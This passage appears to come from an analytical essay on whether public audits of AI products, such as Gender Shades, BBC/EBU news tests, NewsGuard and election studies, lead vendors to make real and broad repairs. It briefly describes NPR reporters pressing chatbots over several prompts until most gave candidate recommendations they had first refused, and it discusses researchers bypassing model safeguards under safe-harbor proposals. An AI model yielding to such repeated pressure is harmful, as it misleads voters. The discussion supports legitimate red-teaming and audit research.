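CCDH has since faced pressure from the US government, which is separate from how vendors respond. Sarah K (2026) writes for CCDH in *We will not be silenced* that its British chief executive, Imran Ahmed, sued to stop the Trump administration from detaining and deporting him over his work. A judge dismissed the suit on 8 September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, but acknowledged that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action". Earlier that year, CCDH had published an estimate that X's chatbot, Grok, generated three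 million sexualised images in 11 days.

### The closing of research tools

Vendors can also close the tools through which they once supplied data. X ended free access to its API in 2023, and Elon Musk said that scammers and bots were abusing it. Meta ran CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers used to track how posts spread on Facebook. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle* treats Meta's cutbacks to the tool as part of the same campaign against independent scrutiny. Meta shut CrowdTangle down in August 2024 and said that its replacement, the Meta Content Library, offered more complete data. That may be true, but researchers have to apply for access, and most commercial newsrooms don't qualify.

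### What resistance says about the power of audits

Supporters of public naming can cite these cases as evidence that audits put pressure on vendors, but the cases don't show that the pressure leads to repairs. X sued because, by its own account, the research was driving away advertisers, and a company has little reason to fight a report that nobody reads. But a vendor can relieve the pressure either by repairing the product or by discrediting the auditor, and Amazon first reacted to its audit by disputing the test.

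These cases also provide no way to estimate how often vendors resist. AlgorithmWatch kept quiet about its own dispute until the NYU shutdown made the news, and it suspects that other groups have never spoken up. Researchers who drop a planned audit after reading the terms of service leave no record. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because vendors that tolerate a test don't make the news. Facebook and X are social networks, where auditors often need data from many users' accounts. Gender Shades required only ordinary customer access, so the vendors had much less to object to.

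### Terms of service and safe harbors

Facebook's terms of service prohibited collecting data "using automated means", even when the volunteers were only sharing what appeared on their own screens. An audit of a recommendation system may need many thousands of observations, so this rule can stop the research even if it doesn't mention research. AI vendors commonly forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards, but researchers have to try to bypass them to test whether they work. Because the terms are a contract, the vendor can sue for breach as well as close the account. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* adds that some companies have turned to anti-hacking laws.

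*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. It also asks developers to protect these researchers' accounts from suspension, because researchers who lose access to the product can't finish their tests, even if they are safe from lawsuits. The paper suggests letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers so that companies don't choose who evaluates them.

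Vendors have adopted parts of this. Anthropic, for example, conditionally promises legal protection in its bug-bounty rules. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other fields, such as finance and health care, gives auditors some way to get confidential information. Raji has separately proposed a US national board to certify AI auditors and oversee their work.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give vetted researchers access to internal data for studying systemic risks. A national regulator, not the platform, approves the researchers. The platform can ask for changes to a request on grounds of security or trade secrets. A separate clause opens publicly visible data to a wider group, including researchers at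 non-profit organisations. The detailed rules for access to internal data took effect on 29 October 2025.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its terms of service barred eligible researchers from scraping public data. X had relied on the same kind of clause against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. But Article 40 of the Act gives researchers access to data about large platforms, not a general right to test AI products, so it would not have helped anyone examine HireVue's software.

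## Did the audit cause the improvement?

An auditor who keeps access to a product can retest it, but a better score doesn't prove that the first audit caused the improvement. Supporters of public naming credit the audit, while doubters say the vendor would have released the same improvement anyway. To decide between them, one has to subtract the progress of comparable products that nobody had named, as with Alder and Birch.

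### The missing baseline in Gender Shades

Raji and Buolamwini's re-audit included two such products, from Amazon and Kairos, whose error on darker-skinned women averaged 26.9 percent in August 2018. At the three named vendors, average error on the same group fell from 30.0 percent in 2017 to 7.5 percent in August 2018. Nobody had tested the Amazon and Kairos products on these photographs in 2017, so the estimated effect of naming a vendor depends on the error rate one assumes for them that year.

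| Assumption about Amazon and Kairos | Average error in 2017 (percent) | Fall by August 2018 (points) | Implied effect of naming (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their error had not moved | 26.9 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Both started level with IBM, the worst named vendor | 34.7 | 7.8 | 14.7 |
| Their error fell by as many points as the named vendors' | 49.4 | 22.5 | 0 |

Raji and Buolamwini warn that their data do not support any conclusion about how fast Amazon's and Kairos's products were improving. The two products scored about the same in 2018 as the named vendors' had in 2017, which could suggest that their error had not changed. If it had not, being named in the audit would explain all of the named vendors' improvement.

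The named vendors very likely improved faster than Amazon and Kairos, which were not named. If naming had no effect, all of them should have improved about equally. Suppose every vendor's error rate fell by the same number of percentage points. Amazon's and Kairos's products would then have started out, on average, barely better than random guessing, and Amazon's error rate would have been about 54 percent, worse than a coin toss. An equal proportional fall is impossible, because the named vendors eliminated three quarters of their errors, and for Amazon and Kairos to have done the same, their average error rate in 2017 would have had to exceed 100 percent.

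It is less certain that the audit made the named vendors improve faster, since there were only five companies. All three named vendors ended with lower error than both of the others, but if naming made no difference and the ranking were random, that would still happen one time in ten. Testing more photographs would not change those odds. The auditors also did not pick the comparison companies at random. One of them, Kairos, had a chief executive who followed Gender Shades closely, and it may have improved its product in response. If so, the comparison understates the audit's effect.

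Error fell most for the group that the audit had highlighted. A general improvement would have produced much the same pattern as a deliberate repair, because error rates for lighter-skinned men were already below 1 percent in 2017 and so could fall by less than one percentage point.

The timing is ambiguous too. IBM apparently began its new version before it heard from the auditors. Microsoft and Megvii released theirs about four and a half months after the *New York Times* story. That was enough time to collect data and retrain a classifier, but the releases could also have been routine updates.

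IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and IBM built its own copy of the audit's test. This is good evidence that the audit influenced what they measured, but weaker evidence about why they improved their products, because a company with a good new score would want to mention the famous study in which it did badly, whatever its reason for improving. Megvii didn't cite the study, and its error rate fell by the most percentage points. The audit probably caused a substantial part of the improvement, but nobody can say how much.

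### The BBC's two rounds

Chatbots change even faster than face classifiers, and several organisations have tested them more than once. In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, and its journalists found significant issues in 51 percent of 362 answers. It published the results in February 2025. In late May and early June, it tested the same four assistants again as part of a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that the share fell to 37 percent of 237 answers.

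The 14-point fall is probably too large to be chance, because a rough calculation that treats the answers as independent gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The BBC had also switched from mostly paid versions of the assistants to free ones, which would tend to hide an improvement. But the questions and some definitions had changed too, and the EBU offers the comparison only as a guide to the overall direction.

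The results for each assistant suggest that a model change, rather than the audit, caused the improvement. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve. Gemini ran on a new model, 2.5 Flash, in the later round, and the share of its answers with significant accuracy issues fell from 46 to 25 percent. The new model is a simpler explanation for that drop than three months of work by Google in response to the BBC. Gemini's sourcing, which the BBC had also criticised, stayed about as bad, with significant issues in 47 percent of answers.

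The wider EBU study covered 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists found significant issues in 45 percent of all 2,709 answers and in 76 percent of Gemini's. The BBC's 37 percent comes from the same round of tests, so the higher figure does not reflect a later decline. The wider study covered many more languages and news sources, and Gemini's sourcing was much worse across the whole group than in the BBC's own sample.

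Those other broadcasters could have served as a useful comparison. The BBC's first study had criticised how the assistants used BBC content, so a vendor might have improved only the answers based on BBC articles. Consistent with this, the number of BBC answers with no direct link to a source fell from 25 to 1, while missing links remained a problem for other organisations and languages. But the assistants may handle English better, and nobody had tested the other broadcasters' content in 2024. The BBC also had no unnamed assistant to compare with, since it named all four that it tested. If it had put the same questions to Claude or Grok in both rounds and withheld their first-round results, it could have estimated how much chatbots were improving anyway.

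### NewsGuard's false-claim series

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has tested chatbots on false claims in the news since 2024. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent of the time a year later.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points to two product changes. Vendors had made their chatbots decline fewer questions and had let them search the web. According to NewsGuard figures quoted in the EBU's report, the chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025. In 2024, they made false claims in response to 18 percent of all prompts, or about 26 percent of the prompts they answered. The end of refusals therefore accounts for roughly half of the 17-point rise, provided that the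 declined questions were about as hard as the others.

NewsGuard published that first year's results without attaching vendors' names to the scores, and first named the vendors in September 2025 (NewsGuard, 2025). A supporter of public naming can therefore argue that only the period after September 2025 is a fair test of the theory. By January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the average at just over 28 percent, so the first change after naming was an improvement.

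The fall was also too small to mean much. The individual scores for August 2025 that The Decoder reports, such as 10 percent for Claude and 16.67 percent for Gemini, are consistent with a test of 30 answers per chatbot. At that sample size, the margin of error on the change in the average is about 7 points, roughly the size of the fall. The true margin is wider, because each round uses only a few false claims and some are easier to spot than others. NewsGuard had also gone from testing ten chatbots to testing eleven. It tested the same eleven products again in May 2026, with another ten claims.

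Perplexity's score changed a lot without public naming. In August 2024, Perplexity debunked every false claim that NewsGuard tried, but a year later it repeated them almost half the time. If its score had instead improved that much after a critical report, the before-and-after result would have looked impressive, but it would have been wrong to credit the report.

NewsGuard audits so many of the leading chatbots that few untested ones remain for comparison. It would be better to compare the period when vendors were anonymous with the period when they were named, especially if NewsGuard releases every vendor's monthly scores from both. NewsGuard could also write two sets of claims for each round, publish one and keep the other for later. It already uses fresh claims each time, which makes it hard for vendors to raise their scores by fixing only the claims already tested, but a change in the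 score may then reflect the claims rather than the chatbots.

For an August 2026 test, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026) reports that six chatbots failed to challenge the narrative in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7 percent. NewsGuard's January figure was 28 percent, but the questions and the selection of chatbots were different, so the two figures don't show a trend. Search engines failed 18 times out of 120, or 15 percent, on the same questions as the chatbots in the August test. That comparison helps a reader choose between products, but a single round can't show which kind was improving faster. Google objected that the questions were "rare"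 and that many of the results NPR counted as failures still gave useful context.

Publication can also change a chatbot's answers without any work by the vendor. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 percent of those that none had. This may be because fact-checkers choose narratives that are easier to disprove, but a chatbot that searches the web can also find the correction. So an auditor who publishes a question with its right answer may improve the score on that question without affecting anything else. But the effect is unreliable. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it had written about them.

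### How much of a change is noise

Chatbots also give different answers to the same question on different days. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to British political topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff judged whether the answers were accurate, current, open about sources and uncertainty, balanced on civic matters, and consistent over time. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some models presented old information as current, and in a handful of cases they were plainly inconsistent, including one that stopped giving a coherent answer.

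Chance variation in a chatbot's answers affects every comparison based on two visits. Suppose a chatbot never changes and has an 80 percent chance of answering each of 22 questions correctly. If an auditor asks all 22 on two different days, the scores will differ by at least three questions (about 14 percentage points) roughly one time in three. That difference is as large as the fall the BBC found, although the BBC used many more answers, so its results were much less noisy. An auditor who asks each question once can easily mistake chance for a repair. Asking each question ten times per visit would prevent most of these mistakes.

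Unlike Gender Shades, Full Fact now has a long series of measurements from before publication, taken over ten weeks. It plans to publish more assessments over the next year, so it can check whether the answers improve faster after its first report than they did during those ten weeks. But the report includes the questions and the model answers, so vendors could fix only those questions. If scores rise, Full Fact will need similar questions that it tested over the same ten weeks but did not publish, to tell whether the vendors made broader improvements.

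### Voting answers before the 2026 midterms

The largest recent audit of this kind concerned the US midterm elections. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned Dewey Digital, part of a consulting firm, to test seven AI products with questions that voters type into Google. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the audit had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October. In an October sample of questions about how to vote, 13.9 percent of answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

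NPR reported the study on 2 November, the day before the election (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). In NPR's own test, reporters posed as New York voters and pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five refused at first, but after two or three prompts, four gave lists to at least some of the voters.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the vendors' replies. OpenAI objected to NPR's experiment, saying it tried to draw out a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about how often the problem arises, but it does not apply to the wrong deadlines, which came from ordinary questions. Anthropic said that part of the larger study had used its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active.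 The researchers replied that they had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

Vendors had raised this objection before. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that after an earlier election audit, Meta and Google also said their consumer chatbots would better reflect their work on voting information. Anthropic said at the time that its safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and perhaps the API later. The objection is reasonable if the chatbot and the API differ. Any such difference will also look like a repair if an auditor tests the API before publication and the website afterwards.

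Anthropic also told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions to improve its responses to people asking for voting advice. Microsoft said it had "made improvements" to how Copilot handles election questions. The audit may not have prompted Anthropic's change, because the company was already working on the subject when it published *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) in April, six months before these results. Neither reply includes a before-and-after error rate.

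The study left out Grok and Meta AI, which could have served as the untargeted rivals if the researchers had quietly asked them the same questions. NPR then named both in its own test, though for recommending candidates rather than for giving wrong deadlines. The best remaining comparison is over time. The researchers collected answers until Election Day, so they can check whether errors fell faster after they published on 26 October than before. This comparison is also imperfect, because the right answer to a question about registration changes once the deadline has passed.

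In another pair of voting tests, errors fell although no audit clearly prompted the change. In autumn 2025 the States United Democracy Center, a non-profit organisation, found factual errors in 6.9 percent of answers from Google's AI search and 8.2 percent of those from ChatGPT. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports no errors from either in January and February 2026. The organisation calls the autumn tests a preliminary investigation and does not mention publishing them before it ran the next ones. If it didn't publish them, the improvement can't have been a response to them. The two rounds are also hard to compare, because the later one covered three states instead of six and asked a wider set of questions. In addition, on about 2 February Google began to replace many of its written election answers with bare lists of links, which contain few statements that could be wrong.

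Different definitions cause a similar problem. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), published in September by ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, reports that 29 percent of answers about voting were faulty, but more than half of those were incomplete or unclear. Outdated and inaccurate answers made up about 12 percent of all answers, close to the 13.9 percent in the October study. Comparing October's figure with the full 29 percent could wrongly suggest that chatbots had halved their errors.

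### Evidence from mines and workplaces

Researchers outside AI have measured the effect of publicity with better comparisons. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a mine safety result alongside Gender Shades as evidence that companies reduce risks when their failures become visible. A 2010 US law required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government already published these records elsewhere, so the law mostly drew more attention to them.

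*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to report in this way with mines whose owners did not, before and after the rule. Relative to the other mines, citations for safety violations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by about 13 percent. The researchers could calculate this because they had earlier records for both groups and many mines in each, whereas the Gender Shades data could not support such a calculation. However, Congress passed the law a few months after an explosion killed 29 miners at a listed company's mine, so listed owners may have been under extra pressure for other reasons.

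*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used a comparison closer to random assignment. In 2009 the US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff of around $40,000. Employers fined slightly above the cutoff were much like those fined slightly below it, but only those above it were likely to get a press release. Johnson compared how other nearby workplaces in the same industry fared afterwards. Those near an employer named in a press release complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

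Both results support the claim that publicity can change what companies do, and they are better evidence of cause than any audit of an AI product. But an OSHA press release announces a fine from a regulator that can also inspect other workplaces, so employers who read it may be responding more to the threat of inspection than to the publicity. Mine owners also face inspections, and the law requires them to keep reporting. A university team or a newspaper has no such power over a chatbot vendor. The results also don't show how large the effect on AI vendors would be, since injuries at thousands of workplaces have little in common with the error rates of a dozen AI products.

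Johnson's result also shows a problem with using rivals as a comparison, because the companies that improved were not the ones in the press release. If AI vendors behave the same way, subtracting Birch's progress from Alder's will remove part of the effect the auditor wants to measure.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The auditors in all these AI studies chose whom to name and what to publish. Random selection would remove that choice. A group of auditors could find 20 faults in each of ten products, confirm each with repeated tests, and have a computer pick half of each vendor's faults at random to publish under the vendor's name. They would give a sealed list of the rest to an outsider. Six months later they would retest all 200, using new questions and ordinary customer accounts that the vendors couldn't recognise. The people marking the answers would not know which faults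 had been published.

Because each vendor would have faults in both halves, its general rate of progress would affect both equally. Suppose publication raised the share of faults that had disappeared after six months from 30 percent to 50 percent. If the faults behaved independently, an experiment of this size would detect that difference about five times in six. It would detect a difference of 10 points only about one time in three, so a null result would not prove that publication is useless. The auditors could also test the case for private reporting directly by reporting some of the faults privately and publishing nothing about them, but they would need more faults to keep each group large enough.

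A vendor might respond to the published faults by fixing a cause they share with the unpublished ones. Both would then disappear, and the audit would look ineffective even though this is the best result for the public. To detect this, the auditors could sort related faults into groups and publish or withhold each group as a whole. They could also leave a few randomly chosen vendors out of the publication entirely. With only ten vendors that comparison would be weak, and the unnamed vendors might still read the report, but it would show whether the named vendors' products improved faster overall.

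Keeping faults secret for an experiment can harm the people who run into them. The auditors should immediately report any fault that could seriously hurt someone and leave it out of the lottery. They could publish the other withheld faults after the re-audit, so that the lottery would determine only the timing of publication.

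## Do repairs reach beyond the published test?

Even when an audit clearly prompts a repair, the repair may cover only the test items, task and groups the auditors chose. This can happen without cheating, because teams tend to improve whatever they measure. In February 2018, IBM's Ruchir Puri told MIT News that the company's new face classifier was "much more balanced in terms of accuracy across the benchmark" that Buolamwini had used. He also described half a million training images and a new neural network, which suggests a broader effort, but only a test on other faces could show whether the improvement extended beyond that benchmark.

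### Old photographs and new ones

In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on Microsoft's and Amazon's gender classifiers, using the Gender Shades portraits and a separate collection of American police photographs. They also trained their own classifier on about 466,000 images that did not include the portraits. The table gives error rates in percent.

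| Classifier | Darker-skinned women, Gender Shades portraits | African-American women, police photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Microsoft | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| The researchers' own | 19.6 | 17.2 |

The researchers' own classifier, which was trained on neither set, gives a rough idea of how hard the two sets are. Its error rate was about 1.14 times as high on the portraits as on the police photographs. If the same ratio held for the commercial products, Microsoft's 3.7 percent error rate on the police photographs would correspond to 4.2 percent on the portraits, almost exactly its actual rate. Amazon's 7.1 percent would correspond to 8.1 percent, but its actual rate was 3.3 percent, or about nine mistakes instead of 22 on the roughly 270 portraits of darker-skinned women. Qiu and colleagues suggest that vendors may have trained on the portraits, which were available by then.

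The evidence is too weak to show that Amazon's repairs don't reach beyond the published test. The portraits show mostly African politicians, classed by skin type, while the police photographs show American women classed by race. The sets may also differ in hairstyles, make-up and lighting, and a difference that helps one classifier can hurt another. Only 540 of Amazon's 1,759 mistakes on African-American women were on photographs that all three classifiers got wrong, so the products clearly have different weaknesses.

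Another uncertainty is that the researchers do not say how they counted undetected faces in the portraits. On the police photographs, they counted a missing answer from Microsoft's software as an error. This hardly affected the results, because the software failed to give an answer for only four of nearly 25,000 photographs of African-American women. If Amazon's software missed a dozen faces in the portraits and the researchers left them out, counting them as errors would remove most of its apparent advantage.

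Fitting to the test could also explain only a small part of Amazon's improvement. In August 2018, its error rate on darker-skinned women in the same portraits was 31.4 percent. Without any fitting, one would expect the later rate to be 8.1 percent, about a quarter of the 2018 rate, so Amazon had substantially repaired the product.

*Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Megvii's Face++ on three more sets of photographs: 1,600 pictures of celebrities assembled for an earlier audit, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020); 597 studio portraits of Americans; and 7,000 everyday photographs from Flickr. The table gives the error gap for gender classification in percentage points.

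| Product | Celebrities | Studio portraits | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 | 0.96 | 20.2 |
| Amazon | 1 | 7.69 | 10 |
| Face++ | 2.5 | 21.25 | 15.8 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the researchers divided the celebrities into four subgroups, the studio portraits into eight and the everyday photographs into 14. With more subgroups, the gap between the best and the worst tends to be larger by chance. But chance can't plausibly account for gaps of 15 or 20 points in the last column, where each subgroup had 500 photographs.

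Face++ has the most worrying result. It misclassified at least 21 percent of the Black women in the studio portraits, which have even light and neutral expressions, much like the parliamentary portraits in Gender Shades. In the 2018 re-audit, it had misclassified only 4.1 percent of darker-skinned women. Either Megvii's repair never worked well far beyond the Gender Shades portraits, or a later version lost it. Nobody has published a 2018 result on the studio portraits, which would show which explanation is right.

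Microsoft's gap of 20.2 points on everyday photographs probably has a different cause. Its software found a face in only 5,717 of the 7,000 and identified gender correctly in about 80 percent. If that 80 percent is a share of all 7,000, the software identified gender correctly for about 98 percent of the faces it found, and its main fault was failing to find Black men's faces. The 2018 re-audit left undetected faces out of its error rates, so it would have missed this kind of fault.

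### Other tasks

Raji and colleagues designed *Saving Face* to find out whether repairs had spread from gender classification to the same products' other functions. In October 2019 they tested Microsoft and Amazon, which earlier audits had named, and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had named. The celebrity photographs show 80 people, 20 from each of the four Gender Shades subgroups. The table again gives error gaps in percentage points.

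| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Estimating age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon, the two named vendors, had almost closed the gender gap. The test portraits were not those used in Gender Shades, and Clarifai's poor result shows that they could still expose the fault, so the repair extended to at least some new faces. On age, however, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of more than 29 points, with darker-skinned women the worst-served group. Raji and colleagues write that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks on which they have been publicly tested.

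That reading fits the numbers, but the study has no age results from before the audits. Microsoft's age gap may have been 45 points in 2017, in which case the repair partly extended to age. Clarifai is also an imperfect comparison, because it had a much smaller age gap than the other two even though nobody had publicly audited it. Lighter-skinned women averaged 32 years old and darker-skinned women 37, which may also explain some of Microsoft's gap between them. That age difference is a poor explanation for Amazon's gap, because Amazon's best results were for lighter-skinned men, who averaged 39.

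The worst-served group varied with the task. Microsoft's and Amazon's systems were least accurate at detecting smiles on lighter-skinned men, and Microsoft's had the most trouble finding the faces of darker-skinned men. An auditor who looked only for the fault Gender Shades reported would have missed both problems.

Face recognition differs more from gender classification. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 recognition algorithms. According to NIST, the algorithms came from 99 developers, and the test used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

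The rate of false matches, in which the software mistakes two people for the same person, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of missed matches, in which it fails to recognize that two images show the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than three. But several algorithms from China had low false-match rates for East Asian faces, and a few of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable differences in false matches between groups, so large gaps are avoidable.

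NIST's results can't show whether any one company had repaired gender classification and neglected recognition, because developers submitted prototypes, which may differ from what they sell, and there were no comparable results from before Gender Shades. Microsoft took part but Amazon did not, because its cloud software was incompatible with NIST's procedures, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*.

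Qiu and colleagues looked for a direct link between gender classification and face recognition, and found that photographs of people whose gender the software got wrong were slightly less likely than others to produce a false match, but more likely to produce a missed one. This partly supports Amazon's objection to judging recognition by gender classification, but by the same logic, Amazon's better score on gender is no evidence that its recognition software treats groups equally.

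### One search term repaired

Image search is an example outside face analysis. The University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) reported that women made up 11 percent of the people in Google's top 100 image results for "CEO", compared with 27 percent of American chief executives. The university later wrote that Google claimed to have fixed this. In 2022, Feng and Shah, in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, confirmed that the results for "CEO" had become more balanced, but when they searched for "CEO United States", Google returned almost only men.

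"Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?" tested searches for ten occupations, with and without a country's name, on Google and the leading search engines of China, South Korea and Russia, and collected more than 18,000 images. All four engines misrepresented the share of women in at least some occupations. Even searches for "CEO" and "chief executive officer" gave noticeably different results.

Feng and Shah conclude that search engines fix such problems one query at a time. They may be right, but they could not see Google's code and had no earlier results for the longer query, which added a country to "CEO". Another possible explanation is that adding a country brings up news photographs of actual chief executives, most of whom are men, instead of stock pictures. Whatever the cause, a re-audit that only repeated the word "CEO" would have recorded a success, even though a searcher who added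 two words saw little improvement.

### How the scoring changes the verdict

Two tests of the same product on nearly the same photographs can lead to different conclusions about whether the vendor has fixed it. IBM ran its new classifier on its own copy of the Gender Shades benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women. The re-audit six months later found 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent, while the re-audit counted every answer.

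In The New York Times' *Facial recognition is accurate, but only if you are a white man* (2018), IBM promised a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy for darker-skinned women. The original audit had found an error rate of 34.7 percent for this group. IBM later reported a rate one-tenth as high, but the re-audit found that the original rate had only halved.

Suppose that software classifies 100 women and gets 17 wrong. If a threshold then excludes the 42 answers with the lowest confidence scores, and two of the remaining 58 are wrong, the error rate falls from 17 to 3.4 percent without any change to the software. These counts are invented, but the two error rates resemble IBM's. A customer who ignores unsure answers may reasonably care about the lower rate, but it is misleading unless the vendor also reports how many people in each group received no answer.

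A change in scoring may explain why *Two-Face* found that accuracy at estimating celebrities' ages had fallen since *Saving Face*, by 17 points at Amazon and 21 at Microsoft. *Two-Face* accepted an estimate within four years of the true age. *Saving Face* described an "8-year acceptance margin", and if that meant eight years either way, the stricter rule alone would have lowered the scores.

Recognition software needs a threshold too: it gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is high enough. Grother and colleagues note that nearly all real systems apply one threshold to everybody, whereas most academic studies hold the false-match rate constant and compare only missed matches. Those studies therefore can't show differences in false-match rates, which were the largest differences NIST found.

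British police had to choose such a setting. In December 2025, Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* described tests of the software that searches the police national database. At a lower setting, the false match rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 5.5 percent for Black people and 9.9 percent for Black women. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces had successfully argued against a measure that addressed the bias, because it produced fewer potential suspects. A customer can therefore undo a vendor's repair. The Home Office says it has since bought an algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. That finding is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect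 a bias that matters.

The choice between percentage points and ratios matters for gaps between groups as well as for changes over time. In an example from the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the error rate falls from 2 to 1 percent for men and from 4 to 2 percent for women. The gap halves in percentage points, but the rate for women is still twice the rate for men. In NIST's March 2025 results, the ten best algorithms falsely matched West Africans on average about 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans.

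That ratio may matter little for unlocking a phone, where false matches are extremely rare. But the federation argues that a large ratio on good photographs may predict many more errors for the same groups on poor ones, such as the surveillance pictures police often use. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the federation's researchers that the difference between racial groups in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. He has a commercial interest in the answer, though he may also have data that outsiders lack.

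### Removing the label

A vendor can also remove a fault by switching off the part of the product where it appeared. In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, which sorts users' pictures by what is in them, had labelled photographs of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised, promised to fix the problem and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. In 2018, when the magazine *Wired* tested the app, a spokesperson confirmed that Google was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to the article in the AI Incident Database.

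The labels were still missing five years later. For The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), reporters searched a collection of 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, though all were in the collection. Google Lens, a separate tool, did not label a gorilla either, but it returned pictures of other gorillas, so the underlying software could apparently recognise one.

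Google told the newspaper that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident and later left Google, defended the removal, "at least for a while", because few people need to search for gorillas and a single mistake does great harm. Her reasoning is a good argument for an emergency measure. But the labels were still missing eight years later, and a re-audit can't count errors in a label that never appears, so no one outside Google could check whether it had repaired the classifier.

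A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the fault also appeared in Google's Nest security camera, which mistook some Black people for animals during internal tests, and that Google fixed it before customers got the product. The removal also spread to Apple, whose photo app found almost no primates in the same test, although the scandal had concerned only Google. Apple declined to explain why.

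These results may be out of date because Google has since moved Photos search to its Gemini models. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that users will get a simple switch for returning to the older version.

### Where the new faces come from

Two former employees told The New York Times that Google Photos had made its mistake because the training data contained too few pictures of Black people. If so, a broad repair requires collecting more such pictures. In 2019, contractors collecting face scans for a Google phone reportedly targeted homeless people and students to find enough people with dark skin. Google executives called this "very disturbing".

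IBM's Diversity in Faces collection was an attempt to fix the same shortage, and VentureBeat's *IBM releases Diversity in Faces, a dataset of over 1 million annotations* welcomed it as progress on bias. Raji and colleagues note that the Flickr photographs IBM used without asking anybody had licences that allowed reuse. But a licence covers the photographer's copyright, not the consent of the person in the picture.

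The privacy risk falls most heavily on the groups the repair should help. Building a balanced collection from a source with few Black faces requires taking a larger share of them. Raji and colleagues admit this problem in their own celebrity benchmark, where a photograph of a Black person in the source was twice as likely to be included as one of a white person. They also couldn't realistically ask 80 celebrities for permission. An audit that counts only errors may therefore reward a vendor for collecting faces in ways the people concerned would reject, so auditors should ask where the new training data came from.

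### How to detect a narrow repair

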